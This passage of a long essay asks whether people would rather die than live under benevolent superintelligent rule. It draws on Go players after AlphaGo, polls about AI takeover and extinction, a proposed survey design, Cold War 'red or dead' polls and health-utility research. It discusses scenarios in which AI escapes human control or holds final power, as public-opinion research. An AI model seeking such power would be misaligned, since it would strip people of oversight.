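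Most other professionals kept playing, and they got better. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to calculate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's preferred move. The quality of human decisions rose markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were better than new moves had been in the past. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found in a separate analysis that the improvement was greater early in the game and among younger players.

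Some of this must be imitation. Professionals now study with programs every day, and a move can be new in human play because the player saw a machine make it. Imitation would do little to answer Lee's complaint, which was about Go's lost artistry rather than the quality of human play. Game records also can't show how players felt, and they leave out anyone who gave up. But if being outranked had demoralized most professionals, it would be surprising to find them working so hard to learn from the programs that outranked them.

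The younger players are especially relevant to Yudkowsky's claim that living among far greater minds would frustrate people even if they had grown up with them. Shin Jin-seo, who was born in 2000 and became the world's leading player, turned professional before AlphaGo but reached his peak when machines already dominated Go. He trains with AI so much that Korean fans pun on his name and artificial intelligence. He evidently still thinks being the best human player is worthwhile, and so do many chess players, who have had longer to get used to machines outplaying them.

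But Go players kept much that people in the pet scenario would lose. Officials keep machines out of human tournaments, so professionals still have rivals they can beat, fans who care whether they win, and a living. The programs give advice only when players ask for it. Players are no longer the best at Go, but they have lost no power over their own lives, so Go is a good test of how people respond to losing status but not of how they respond to subordination. Lee was also able to retire from Go and went on to design board games and give talks about AI, whereas probably no one could retire from a world run by a superintelligence.

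## What the public says about superintelligence and AI rule

Go players have lost their rank to machines, but nobody has yet lived under machines that hold final power over people, so pollsters have to describe that prospect and ask about it. They ask what people expect, what they fear, what they want governments to do, and which future they would prefer. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The same person may expect machines to take over without worrying about it, and may support a ban on superintelligence but still prefer being kept as a machine's pet to dying.

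Only a question about preferences can show whether people would rather die than live under machines, and pollsters have asked very few of those.

### The futures in *Life 3.0*

Max Tegmark ran a large survey to accompany his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. He asked people whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's twelve futures they preferred. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people to take part.

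*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each future in a sentence or two. Six relate to who would hold power after superintelligence.

| Future | What happens | Who holds the final power? |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is good | Machines |
| Protector god | An almost all-powerful AI makes people happy but hides, so that they feel in control | Machines |
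| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate | Machines |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use it for good or ill | Humans |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who are as proud of them as of a clever child | Machines, after humans die out |
| Conquerors | An AI decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them | Machines, after humans die out |

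In the others, people and machines share the world under various property rules, an AI does little except stop anyone from building a rival, or humans never build a superintelligence.

Tegmark presented the results only as charts, and nobody seems to have published the percentages in writing. They would be of limited use anyway, because the respondents had chosen to take a survey about a book on AI, and their large number doesn't make them typical. A list of favourites also doesn't show how people rank the futures they like least. If hardly anyone picked the zookeeper or the conquerors, we still wouldn't know which of the two people prefer.

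The scenario descriptions also make the answers hard to interpret. The zookeeper is the closest of the twelve to the pet scenario, but its humans lament their fate, while most of the dictator's subjects approve of their ruler. Someone who prefers the dictator may simply prefer being content to being miserable. Much of the disagreement between Sparrow, Yudkowsky and their critics is about whether well-kept humans would be miserable, but Conn's summary already describes them as unhappy.

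The protector god is the most interesting of these futures because people in it feel in control but aren't. Sparrow would say that they have a master, like anyone else ruled by a machine. If many people chose this future over the benevolent dictator, that would suggest they care more about feeling in control than about having it.

### What people expect

Most polls about powerful AI have asked for predictions. In December 2023 the pollster YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how a superintelligence, which it described as more intellectually capable than the smartest humans, would treat people. Forty-two per cent expected it to treat people poorly and 15 per cent expected it to treat them well. The other 43 per cent gave neither answer.

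YouGov suggested that decades of films like *The Terminator* might explain this. But Britons were even more pessimistic about how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human. Half expected people to treat it poorly, and 15 per cent expected them to treat it well. Britons may distrust whichever side has more power, whether human or machine.

Yahoo and YouGov put five predictions to 1,770 US adults in October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, these were the shares who thought each one somewhat or very likely:

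- AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can: 64 per cent.
- AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it anymore: 63 per cent.
- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence: 61 per cent.
- AI will become advanced enough to help with problems like cancer and climate change: 60 per cent.
- AI will destroy humanity: 53 per cent.

At least 24 per cent must have thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too advanced for humans to control. A person can hold both views consistently, because a machine could escape control without being more intelligent than people, and because two outcomes that can't both happen could each be "somewhat likely". Still, the combination is odd, and many people probably judged each of the five statements on its own.

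Pollsters have asked about extinction far more often than about subordination. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023, partly to test how much earlier results depended on wording. Three polls followed in autumn 2026. Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico in September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of that month. In October, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, and The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

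| Poll of US adults | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| Earlier YouGov poll, 2023 | Extinction from AI is somewhat or very likely, with no time limit | 44% |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
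| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | The risk of extinction is high | 33% |

Politico's 63 per cent includes 26 per cent who called the risk only moderate, 20 per cent who called it significant, and 17 per cent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The last two groups add up to 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who told Ipsos that the risk was high. The two polls therefore roughly agree once the answers are comparable, and public alarm did not fall by more than half between September and October 2026. Most of the spread in the table probably comes from wording, though opinion has very likely become more pessimistic since 2023 as well. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious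 But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* sensibly warns that majority opinion on this subject is not a good guide to reality.

The October poll also included the recent question closest to the issue of dependence on machines. Sixty-two per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. This resembles Butler's worry that people would become too dependent on machines to give them up. But some respondents may have been thinking of small choices, such as where to eat, and people who couldn't make those choices without a chatbot could still vote to switch the chatbots off.

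Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half of them put the probability at 5 per cent or more. Combining the two outcomes makes sense for measuring existential risk, but a person choosing between death and subordination would need to compare them.

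### What people fear

The word "concerned", which Quinnipiac and many other pollsters use, doesn't distinguish between how likely people think an event is and how much they dread it. Rethink Priorities pointed this out about the earlier YouGov poll, in which 18 per cent of people were very concerned that AI might end the human race and 28 per cent were somewhat concerned. These respondents might have meant that it was probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they were anxious about it.

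Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. Seventy-two per cent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. Only 4 per cent thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 per cent who named nuclear war. Worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do general harm than with expecting it to surpass human intelligence, which gives little support to Turing's guess that inferiority itself would trouble people most. The answers are from early 2023, and daily worry may well have grown since.

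Newer polls suggest that people fear what others will do with AI more than what AI will do on its own. In *Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News reports a September 2026 YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more of them worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac ranked the two worries in the same order. Someone who fears a human with a powerful machine may be reassured by the idea of a kind machine that no human can command.

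None of these questions distinguishes fear of cruel rule by AI from dislike of benevolent rule by AI. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may be thinking of killer robots, and might or might not object to a benevolent AI that governed better than their current government.

### What people want governments to do

Americans have told pollsters fairly consistently that they do not want anyone to build superintelligence soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the main academic evidence, which comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey. The survey put the same questions to 1,232 US adults in late 2021 and 1,169 others in spring 2023, and additional questions to another 1,099 between May and July 2023. In 2023, 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported banning sentient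 AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. People also felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021.

In September 2023 YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, 63 per cent of voters thought regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults that the institute commissioned in autumn 2025. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, more like the oversight of medicines than self-regulation by the industry, and a majority opposed developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute has a stake in this result because it campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until the technology is safe and the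 public supports it. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announces that campaign and cites a poll to show that the public does not support superintelligence. The institute's stake could have influenced its poll, since sponsors choose which questions to ask, though organisations with no such campaign have found similar opinions.

By October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Of the results here, this is the closest to a measure of who people think should hold power. But respondents could call any number of goals important, and about as many wanted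 the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, but his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. Respondents may have understood "human control" as keeping the power to govern, avoiding a massacre or staying in work.

People can also want more AI while wanting to keep control of it. In the CBS poll, very few people thought AI development should stop completely, because most wanted the United States to stay competitive and hoped for medical breakthroughs. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted development to continue, and 22 per cent did not know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have used a major AI tool, but that they are much less comfortable with AI making decisions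 about them.

Opinion outside the United States looks broadly similar, at least on regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China, it was too small to rule out chance.

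Support for a ban on superintelligence can't show how many people would find life under machines unbearable once the machines were in power. People who support a ban are choosing a world without superintelligence, which is the easiest alternative to being a machine's pet. Almost everyone who has written in defence of life under kind machines could also support a ban, at least for a while.

### Has anyone asked the question?

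The closest recent poll comes from Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI developers hope for. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that respondents did not see Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. This is much better evidence about preferences than a poll on regulation, because respondents were judging futures that were supposed to be good. But people can reject a proposed utopia without preferring death to it.

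No representative poll seems to have asked people whether they would rather die or live under AI rule, although pollsters asked a similar question about communism and nuclear war. A longer survey may have included the question unnoticed, but it has not become part of the debate. So nobody can responsibly say what share of the public would rather die than live as pets of machines. That share can't be inferred from how many people fear AI, expect it to take over or want to ban it.

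### A question that would measure it

A pollster could ask the following:

> Imagine that machines far more intelligent than any person make the final decisions about what happens to humans. Nobody can overrule them or switch them off, and this will never change. The machines treat people well, and always will. People are healthy and comfortable, choose their own friends and partners, and decide how to spend their days.
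>
> If these were the only two possibilities, which would you choose for yourself?
>
> - To live out a normal lifespan in this world
> - To die painlessly now
> - I have no preference
> - I don't know

The description leaves out "pet", "zoo", "slave" and "dictator" because each word sways how people feel about the arrangement. It also leaves out whether the people are happy, which was the problem with the zookeeper. It mentions friends, partners and daily life because people who imagine losing those would be rejecting something much worse than losing a say in where civilisation goes. A pollster who wanted to study the harsher version could remove that sentence for some of the sample.

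The question uses the word "painlessly" so that people don't choose life under the machines just to avoid a painful death. It uses "now" and "a normal lifespan" because everyone dies eventually, and because some people would find an endless life under machines far worse than one of ordinary length. It has no option to fight back because people who picked that would be risking death rather than choosing it.

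Pollsters should ask people separately to compare a world run by machines with today's world and with an uprising against the machines. For the uprising, they could use the standard gamble to find the lowest chance of success at which people would join.

Respondents should answer for themselves first and then for humanity, with the wording "all humans die painlessly now". Choosing death only for oneself is very different from thinking the species should end with dignity, and reports of people who "prefer extinction" would not distinguish between these views.

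To test whether people object to losing power or to being outclassed, half the sample should read a version in which the machines are just as brilliant and life is just as comfortable, but people make the final decisions and can switch the machines off without suffering for it. If about as many people choose death in this version, they are probably objecting to being outclassed. If far fewer do, the loss of power matters more.

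The British poll suggests that many people will not believe the machines would be kind, and they may answer as if the kindness were a trick. The pollster should ask afterwards whether they had imagined the machines turning on people, and report separate results for those who had not. The pollster should keep the other answers too, because people who can't imagine a kind ruler may be the ones who care most about freedom.

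The most important addition is a baseline question, asked before any mention of machines, in which all respondents choose between living out their present life and dying painlessly now. Some people are suffering badly enough to choose death in any case, and some will tick an absurd answer for fun. In 2013 Public Policy Polling found that 4 per cent of American voters agreed that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. If 4 per cent chose death over life under machines, and 3.5 per cent had also chosen death over their present lives, the prospect of machine rule would explain very little of the result, even though a newspaper might report that millions of Americans would rather die.

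The sample would have to be large. Suppose 1,000 people read each version, and 5 per cent choose death under the machines' rule while 3 per cent do when people keep control. That difference of 20 people would barely be statistically significant. Some participants will have had thoughts of suicide, so researchers should tell everyone in advance what the questions are about, let them skip any, and tell them where to find help.

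Researchers could also use Lundgren and Tallberg's method and ask people to choose between pairs of futures that differ in several ways at once, such as how long people live, how comfortable they are, how likely the machines are to stay kind and whether anyone can switch them off. With enough choices, researchers could estimate how much comfort people would give up to keep the ability to switch the machines off, and whether people would still want that ability if the machines were certain to stay kind. This would test Sparrow's view of freedom better than a choice between machines and death, which almost everyone may answer the same way.

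### Are these settled attitudes?

People will answer questions they have never thought about, and Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls about AI risk might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". Its own results gave some reason for concern, because 48 per cent of people expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9 per cent in a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier. Opinion can't have changed that much so quickly. Monmouth had offered fewer answers, and its description of AI as computers that can think for themselves may have made people imagine something more hostile.

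*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports similarly odd median forecasts from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey: two years until artificial general intelligence, five until human-level AI and five until superintelligence. Many researchers use the first two terms for roughly the same thing, so many respondents were probably reacting to unfamiliar phrases.

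Public knowledge of AI is also limited. The Future of Life Institute (2025) calls it "broad, but not deep" in its fuller analysis of the 2025 poll. Forty-six per cent of people used AI tools at least weekly, while 44 per cent had barely or never used them. Just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans. People who don't know whether today's systems can deceive them are unlikely to have a considered view on whether to trust one with humanity's future.

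General feelings about AI look steadier. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It has hardly moved since, and was 52 per cent in June 2026. Other measures have changed more. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* links to a finding that Americans are now twice as likely as in 2022 to rate computers as more intelligent than people.

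A national average can stay steady while individuals change their minds, because as many people may be growing more worried as less worried. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again, but Anthis and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken part before.

Fear of AI isn't entirely new either. In a 2018 poll for the Brookings Institution, listed by AI Impacts, 32 per cent of people thought AI was a threat to humans and 24 per cent did not. In another Brookings poll that year, 52 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that robots would take over most human activities within 30 years, and a quarter said they were not sure. The idea was familiar enough for most people to give an answer years before ChatGPT.

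Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinions about regulating AI to change as people experience its effects, much as opinions about nuclear power have shifted after major events. The polls of autumn 2026 may be an example. Politico's poll began the day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, while warnings that AI could kill everyone were in the news. Some respondents may have been reacting to that week's headlines.

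People may not act even on firm opinions. Anthis and colleagues point to online privacy, which people say they care about a great deal but do little to protect. They argue that attitudes still deserve weight because people often want rules that they fail to follow on their own, as when they vote for compulsory recycling after years of not bothering to recycle. Similarly, a voter might sincerely want humans to stay in charge of AI but gradually let a program choose her investments, her doctor and eventually her candidate because it is convenient.

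People probably do want humans to keep control of AI, since polls find this under many wordings and among supporters of both main American parties. They are much less likely to have a preference between death and a comfortable life under machines before a pollster asks, because most have never had a reason to form one. Pollsters who do ask should give respondents a chance to discuss the question with someone who disagrees, ask them again a month after the first poll, and count only the answers that stay the same.

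## What Cold War polls found about death and subjugation

In October 1961, during a tense dispute with the Soviet Union over Berlin, Gallup gave Americans a choice that resembles the one between death and rule by machines. It asked them to suppose they had to decide "between fighting an all-out nuclear war or living under communist rule". Eighty per cent said they would fight.

The poll falls well short of showing that most Americans preferred death to life under a master, mainly because people who choose war are choosing a risk of death rather than certain death. It is still worth studying because many respondents thought the war might really come. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports that 53 per cent of Americans in September 1961 expected another world war within five years.

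### Red or dead

The slogan "better dead than red", in which red meant communist, caught on in the United States in the late 1950s. Campaigners against nuclear weapons used the reverse, "better red than dead". The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, attributed that version to West German friends of peace, though people often credit it to him.

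He did agree with it, writing in 1958 that if the only alternatives were communist domination and human extinction, domination would be the lesser evil. He wanted both sides to disarm, but if the Soviet Union refused, he was willing for the West to disarm alone. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist who now fiercely opposed communism, attacked this position in the *New Leader* magazine in April 1958, and the two men argued there into the summer.

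Russell's main argument was that tyranny, unlike extinction, can end. As long as people survived, he thought, the future might be far better than the past. His example was the Mongol Empire, where he thought Genghis Khan's rule was horrible but Kublai Khan's, not long afterwards, was admirable. He later admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples to the contrary. In the end he preferred survival because it left room for hope, which he acknowledged was not a logical argument.

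In *Trafalgar Square*, a chapter of his autobiography, Russell recalled that he and Hook had both found it difficult to keep their debate logical. He wrote that Hook thought Russian rule of the world would be so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to end. Hook (1962), however, called it "patently absurd" to suppose that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror had prevented both so far, and might go on doing so until the two sides disarmed together under proper controls. He also warned that if the West disarmed, it might end up "both Red and Dead", since disarming would not guarantee that anyone survived.

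Russell was therefore comparing two certainties, while Hook was defending a policy that carried some risk of war. A person could agree with both if she preferred communist rule to extinction but thought that the West's weapons made war unlikely and that giving them up would make communist rule almost certain.

They did disagree about what survival is worth. Hook thought the Cold War was about people's freedom to choose their own way of life and to say "no" to tyranny. He rejected the idea that such ideals mean nothing unless someone is sure to survive, and he thought that people who put survival above everything else would betray anyone to stay alive. That last argument is about character more than quality of life. A prisoner may refuse to betray a friend, even though the guards will shoot him for refusing, just because he thinks he has no right to save his life that way. He need not think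 that his life after the betrayal would be worse than death.

The argument continued after the Berlin crisis and the *New Leader* exchange. The American diplomat George Kennan later endorsed "red than dead" in an interview with the *New York Times Magazine*. *Civil Defense* replied, much as Hook had, that the United States had stayed free without a nuclear war since 1945 and that its task was to go on doing so. This is a good answer to someone recommending surrender, but it doesn't address what the pollsters wanted to know, which was whether a person would prefer communist rule or death if she had to choose.

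### What people said

In *Seeing Red*, White gives the wording and full result of the American poll. *Time* magazine reported a British Gallup poll from the same crisis.

| Poll | Nuclear war | Communist rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1961 | 80% | 6% | 14% (no opinion) |
| Britain, Berlin crisis | 21% | 31% | 48% (refused to answer) |

*Better Dead Than Red*, an online history exhibit, puts the American share at 82 per cent but names neither the pollster nor the question. The 80 per cent figure is safer, though the difference hardly matters.

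Among people who made a choice, 7 per cent of Americans and 60 per cent of Britons preferred communist rule. But the two groups may have been answering different questions. Time gives the British question as "Would you rather be Red than dead?" and calls it loaded, but describes the second answer as preferring nuclear war to subjugation. Someone asked about nuclear war may expect to survive it, which the word "dead" rules out.

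Nearly half the British sample refused to choose. Some may have had no opinion, but others probably objected to the question, as Hook did. In the same poll, 81 per cent had faith in a summit meeting, and only one person in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war. More people were willing to fight for their own freedom than for Berlin's, which suggests that they considered what was at stake.

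Americans had been just as combative several years earlier. The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War* describes a survey of 6,500 people that the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed in the summer of 1954, before either side had intercontinental missiles. People were slightly pessimistic about stopping communism from taking over the rest of Europe and Asia without a world war, and they overwhelmingly favoured fighting. Yet when asked what they worried about in general, most mentioned their own affairs, and only 1 per cent mentioned communists or threats to civil liberties.

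Some Americans may also have been afraid that if they said they preferred communist rule to nuclear war, they would be mistaken for communists. White reports that in 1954, 72 per cent thought it a good idea to report neighbours suspected of communism to the FBI, and 51 per cent thought an admitted communist should go to jail. If some people did hide their preference, more than 6 per cent preferred communist rule. Fear is unlikely to explain most of the 80 per cent, though.

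### Why choosing war is not preferring death

The standard gamble, a method health economists use to score illnesses, also shows that choosing war reveals little. Suppose a woman scores a free life at 1, death at 0 and life under communism at *s*. She thinks a war has a 40 per cent chance of leaving her alive and free and will otherwise kill her, so its expected value to her is 0.4.

She will therefore choose war whenever *s* is below 0.4. She might score life under communism at 0.3, well above death, and still tell Gallup that she would fight. Her answer shows only that *s* is below 0.4. It would show that she rates life under communism below death only if she thought she had no chance of surviving the war as a free woman.

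A more realistic calculation would allow for the damage, since a free life in a country that has just been through a nuclear war would be much worse than a free life now. If she scores that postwar life at 0.5, war is worth only 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and choosing it shows that *s* is below 0.2. She might also survive the war but end up under communism, which would leave her no worse off than surrendering. If free life after the war still scores 1, but there is also a 20 per cent chance of surviving under communist rule, war is worth 0.4 + 0.2*s*, and she will choose it whenever *s* is below 0.5.

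So a pollster who wants to know what people think of subjugation has to find out how they rate their chances of surviving a nuclear war. Gallup asked Americans this several months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Lyons reports in *Facing Fear in America* that 5 per cent rated their chances in an all-out nuclear war as very good, 37 per cent as 50-50, and 52 per cent as poor.

For people who gave themselves even odds of surviving, choosing war shows only that *s* was below 0.5, or somewhat lower once they allowed for the damage. But many people thought their chances were poor. If the same people had answered both polls in the same way, at least 32 per cent of Americans (80 + 52 − 100) must have chosen war while expecting that they probably wouldn't survive it. This figure is only a rough guide, because the polls were more than a year apart and used different samples. But if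 "poor" meant about one chance in ten, these people put *s* below 0.1, which means life under communism would have been worth almost nothing to them.

Even then, the calculation assumes that people were thinking only of themselves. A father might expect to die in the war and choose it anyway, hoping that his children would grow up free. We could infer very little from his answer about whether he would rather be dead than live under communism himself.

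### What kind of war they had in mind

Russell was writing about the end of humanity, but most Americans who told Gallup they would fight probably imagined something less terrible. Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters* describes a Michigan State University survey of 3,514 adults. In that survey, 85 per cent rejected the idea that an attack would destroy morale so badly that the country couldn't rebuild, and 79 per cent expected law and order to return after a little while.

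*The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) summarises interviews with householders in nine north-eastern communities in early 1963. Seventy-one per cent believed that the United States could successfully defend itself against nuclear missiles. Levine and Modell call this "startling" and say the public was overconfident. Anti-missile missiles were not yet working, so most of these people were relying on deterrence or existing defences. Only 35 per cent thought people in their neighbourhood had even chances or better of surviving an attack, but 71 per cent thought so if those people were in fallout shelters.

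People who chose war expecting to deter or defeat the enemy were giving up less than the word "dead" suggests. But in the Michigan State survey, 30 per cent said they wouldn't want to live through an attack if most of their friends and neighbours were dead. A woman who felt that way, and who expected her friends and neighbours to die, would consider surviving worse than dying. If she still chose war, and was thinking only of her own life, she would be ranking communism below death. The published percentages do not show how many people were in that position.

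Only 3 per cent of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. This pessimism could explain part of the difference between the two countries, even if people in both felt the same about communism. Suppose an American and a Briton both score communist rule at 0.2. The American will fight if he thinks war offers a 30 per cent chance of a free life, but the Briton will not if he thinks the chance is 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, if Britons did expect to die, the 21 per cent who chose war are better evidence of a real horror of subjugation than the 80 per cent of Americans who did.

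### What people did when war came closer

People who say they would fight a nuclear war may act differently when one looks possible. In September 1962, a month before the missile crisis, Gallup asked Americans about sending troops to Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro's communist government. Smith found that 51 per cent thought an invasion would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Only 19 per cent of that group wanted to invade, compared with 36 per cent of those who thought all-out war unlikely.

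Communist rule in Cuba was a different prospect from communist rule in the United States, so the figures don't contradict what Americans had told Gallup the year before. They do suggest that the risk of nuclear war affected people's views, even when they detested the enemy. President Kennedy chose a course between war and giving way when he announced a naval blockade instead of an invasion, and 84 per cent of 553 people who had heard his speech approved.

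They also did very little to prepare for the war they said they would fight. Researchers interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities during the last days of the missile crisis and just after it, and only about 4 per cent had done anything for their safety because of the crisis. In 1962, according to Gizmodo, 1.4 per cent of Americans had a fallout shelter. Indifference was not the only reason, since two-thirds of people thought a shelter cost more than most families could afford. But some of those who chose war in 1961 may well have been declaring which side they were on rather than planning what they would do.

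Americans were also less willing to keep fighting for someone else's freedom. In April 1971, Gallup asked whether the United States should accept the best compromise it could get in Vietnam, even if the communists might eventually take over the South, or fight on until it could prevent a takeover. White reports that 54 per cent preferred the compromise and 37 per cent preferred to fight on. In the same poll, 58 per cent said a communist takeover of South Vietnam would upset them more than a humiliating American defeat, while 18 per cent said the opposite. This was only one question about one war, but most respondents minded the loss of freedom, even other people's, more than the damage to their country's standing.

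### How far this applies to machines

The choice Gallup offered is more like deciding whether to rise up against machines than choosing between a machine's care and certain death, because in both the war and the uprising people risk their lives to escape another party's power. Hook's objection also applies to machines, because until someone builds a superintelligence, people can still try to avoid both subjection and extinction. Anyone who tells them to pick one leaves out the option most of them want.

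But Americans in 1961 pictured communist rule as cruel. Gallup had repeatedly asked people to rate communism on a scale from plus 5 to minus 5, and in 1954, 94 per cent chose minus 5. In a 1983 survey that White describes, 91 per cent believed that people in communist countries risked jail for speaking their minds, and 75 per cent believed that they always had to fear the police. Because these are objections to cruelty, a woman who would risk her life to escape the secret police might not risk anything to escape a machine that kept her healthy and let her say what she liked. A poll that described gentle communists would be much more useful for judging the pet scenario, but few people in 1961 would have found the description believable.

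Hatred of the enemy can also fade for reasons that have little to do with how much people value freedom. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* shows that 91 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Russia in September 1954, but only 30 per cent did in July 1973, when relations had improved. Views hardened again later in the decade. By the 1980s, according to *Public mood*, a majority of Americans still opposed communism but did not want to be assertive with the Soviets. If Gallup had repeated its 1961 question in 1973, fewer people might have chosen war, even if they valued their freedom as much as before.

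National loyalty probably also raised the share who chose war. Americans were being asked whether they would stand by their country against a rival that had long threatened it, and many of the men had already fought in a war, so refusing could feel like desertion. Machines would not belong to a rival nation in the same way, and it's unclear whether Americans would feel as loyal to humanity as they do to their country. Respondents in 1961 also had a practical reason to sound determined. Soviet leaders were less likely to attack if they believed Americans would fight, so saying "fight" might help prevent the war. A superintelligence that could defeat any resistance would have little reason to be deterred by such answers.

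The largest difference is that human rulers can lose power. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. A Polish woman who was 30 during the Berlin crisis was 58 when Poland held its first partly free election. Her years under communism were a loss, but Russell was right that a tyranny might end within a lifetime. Life under communism was worth more because it came with some chance of later freedom, and a person deciding in 1961 whether to fight could include that chance in *s*.

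If machines held power permanently, this part of the score would disappear, and people would have more reason to fight at the start but much less chance of winning. Suppose a man scores permanent life under machines at 0.2 and thinks an uprising has one chance in a hundred of leaving him free. He should submit, although he might well have fought the Soviet Union at even odds. Anyone who joined such an uprising purely for his own sake would have to score life under machines below 0.01, which is very close to preferring death. The Americans who chose war in 1961 mostly thought they had better odds than that, so we can't infer from their answers how many people would make the same choice against a superintelligence.

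## How people fare after losing independence or standing

The Americans who told Gallup in 1961 that they would fight a nuclear war rather than accept communism were partly predicting how bad communism would be for them, but they never found out whether they were right. Similar predictions in medicine are easier to check. Researchers can ask people whether they would rather die than live paralysed, on a ventilator or in constant need of care, and compare their answers with what people already living in these conditions say about their lives.

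People who say that life under machines would be unbearable are making the same kind of forecast as healthy people who say that life with paralysis would be unbearable, and researchers know a good deal about how accurate such forecasts are. The comparison is limited, because a hospital patient is ill and her carers answer to other people, so her situation is not much like that of a person kept as a pet by a machine.

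### Conditions people call worse than death

Health researchers call a condition a state worse than death if a person says they would rather die than live in it. To measure how much worse, they reverse the standard gamble by offering a choice between certain death and a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the person in the condition. Full health scores 1 and death scores 0, so if the person finds the two options equally good, the condition scores −*p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Someone who would need at least a 20 per cent chance of a cure to choose the treatment scores the condition at −0.25, and someone who would need at least 50 per cent scores it at −1. The same question would work for the pet scenario, with a return to human control in place of the cure.

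Other researchers ask people to choose between descriptions of different lives, and calculate from many such choices which conditions people consider worse than death. *Does context matter?* reports an experiment of this kind in Britain, Ireland and Australia, using a standard questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and anxiety. In Britain, 12.2 per cent of the possible conditions came out worse than death when people were given no further context, and 24.6 per cent did when they imagined having three months to live with limited support. The share of conditions rose from 15.5 to 32.5 per cent in Australia and from 5.3 to 14.7 per cent in Ireland. People can therefore judge the same symptoms better or worse than death depending on the circumstances they imagine.

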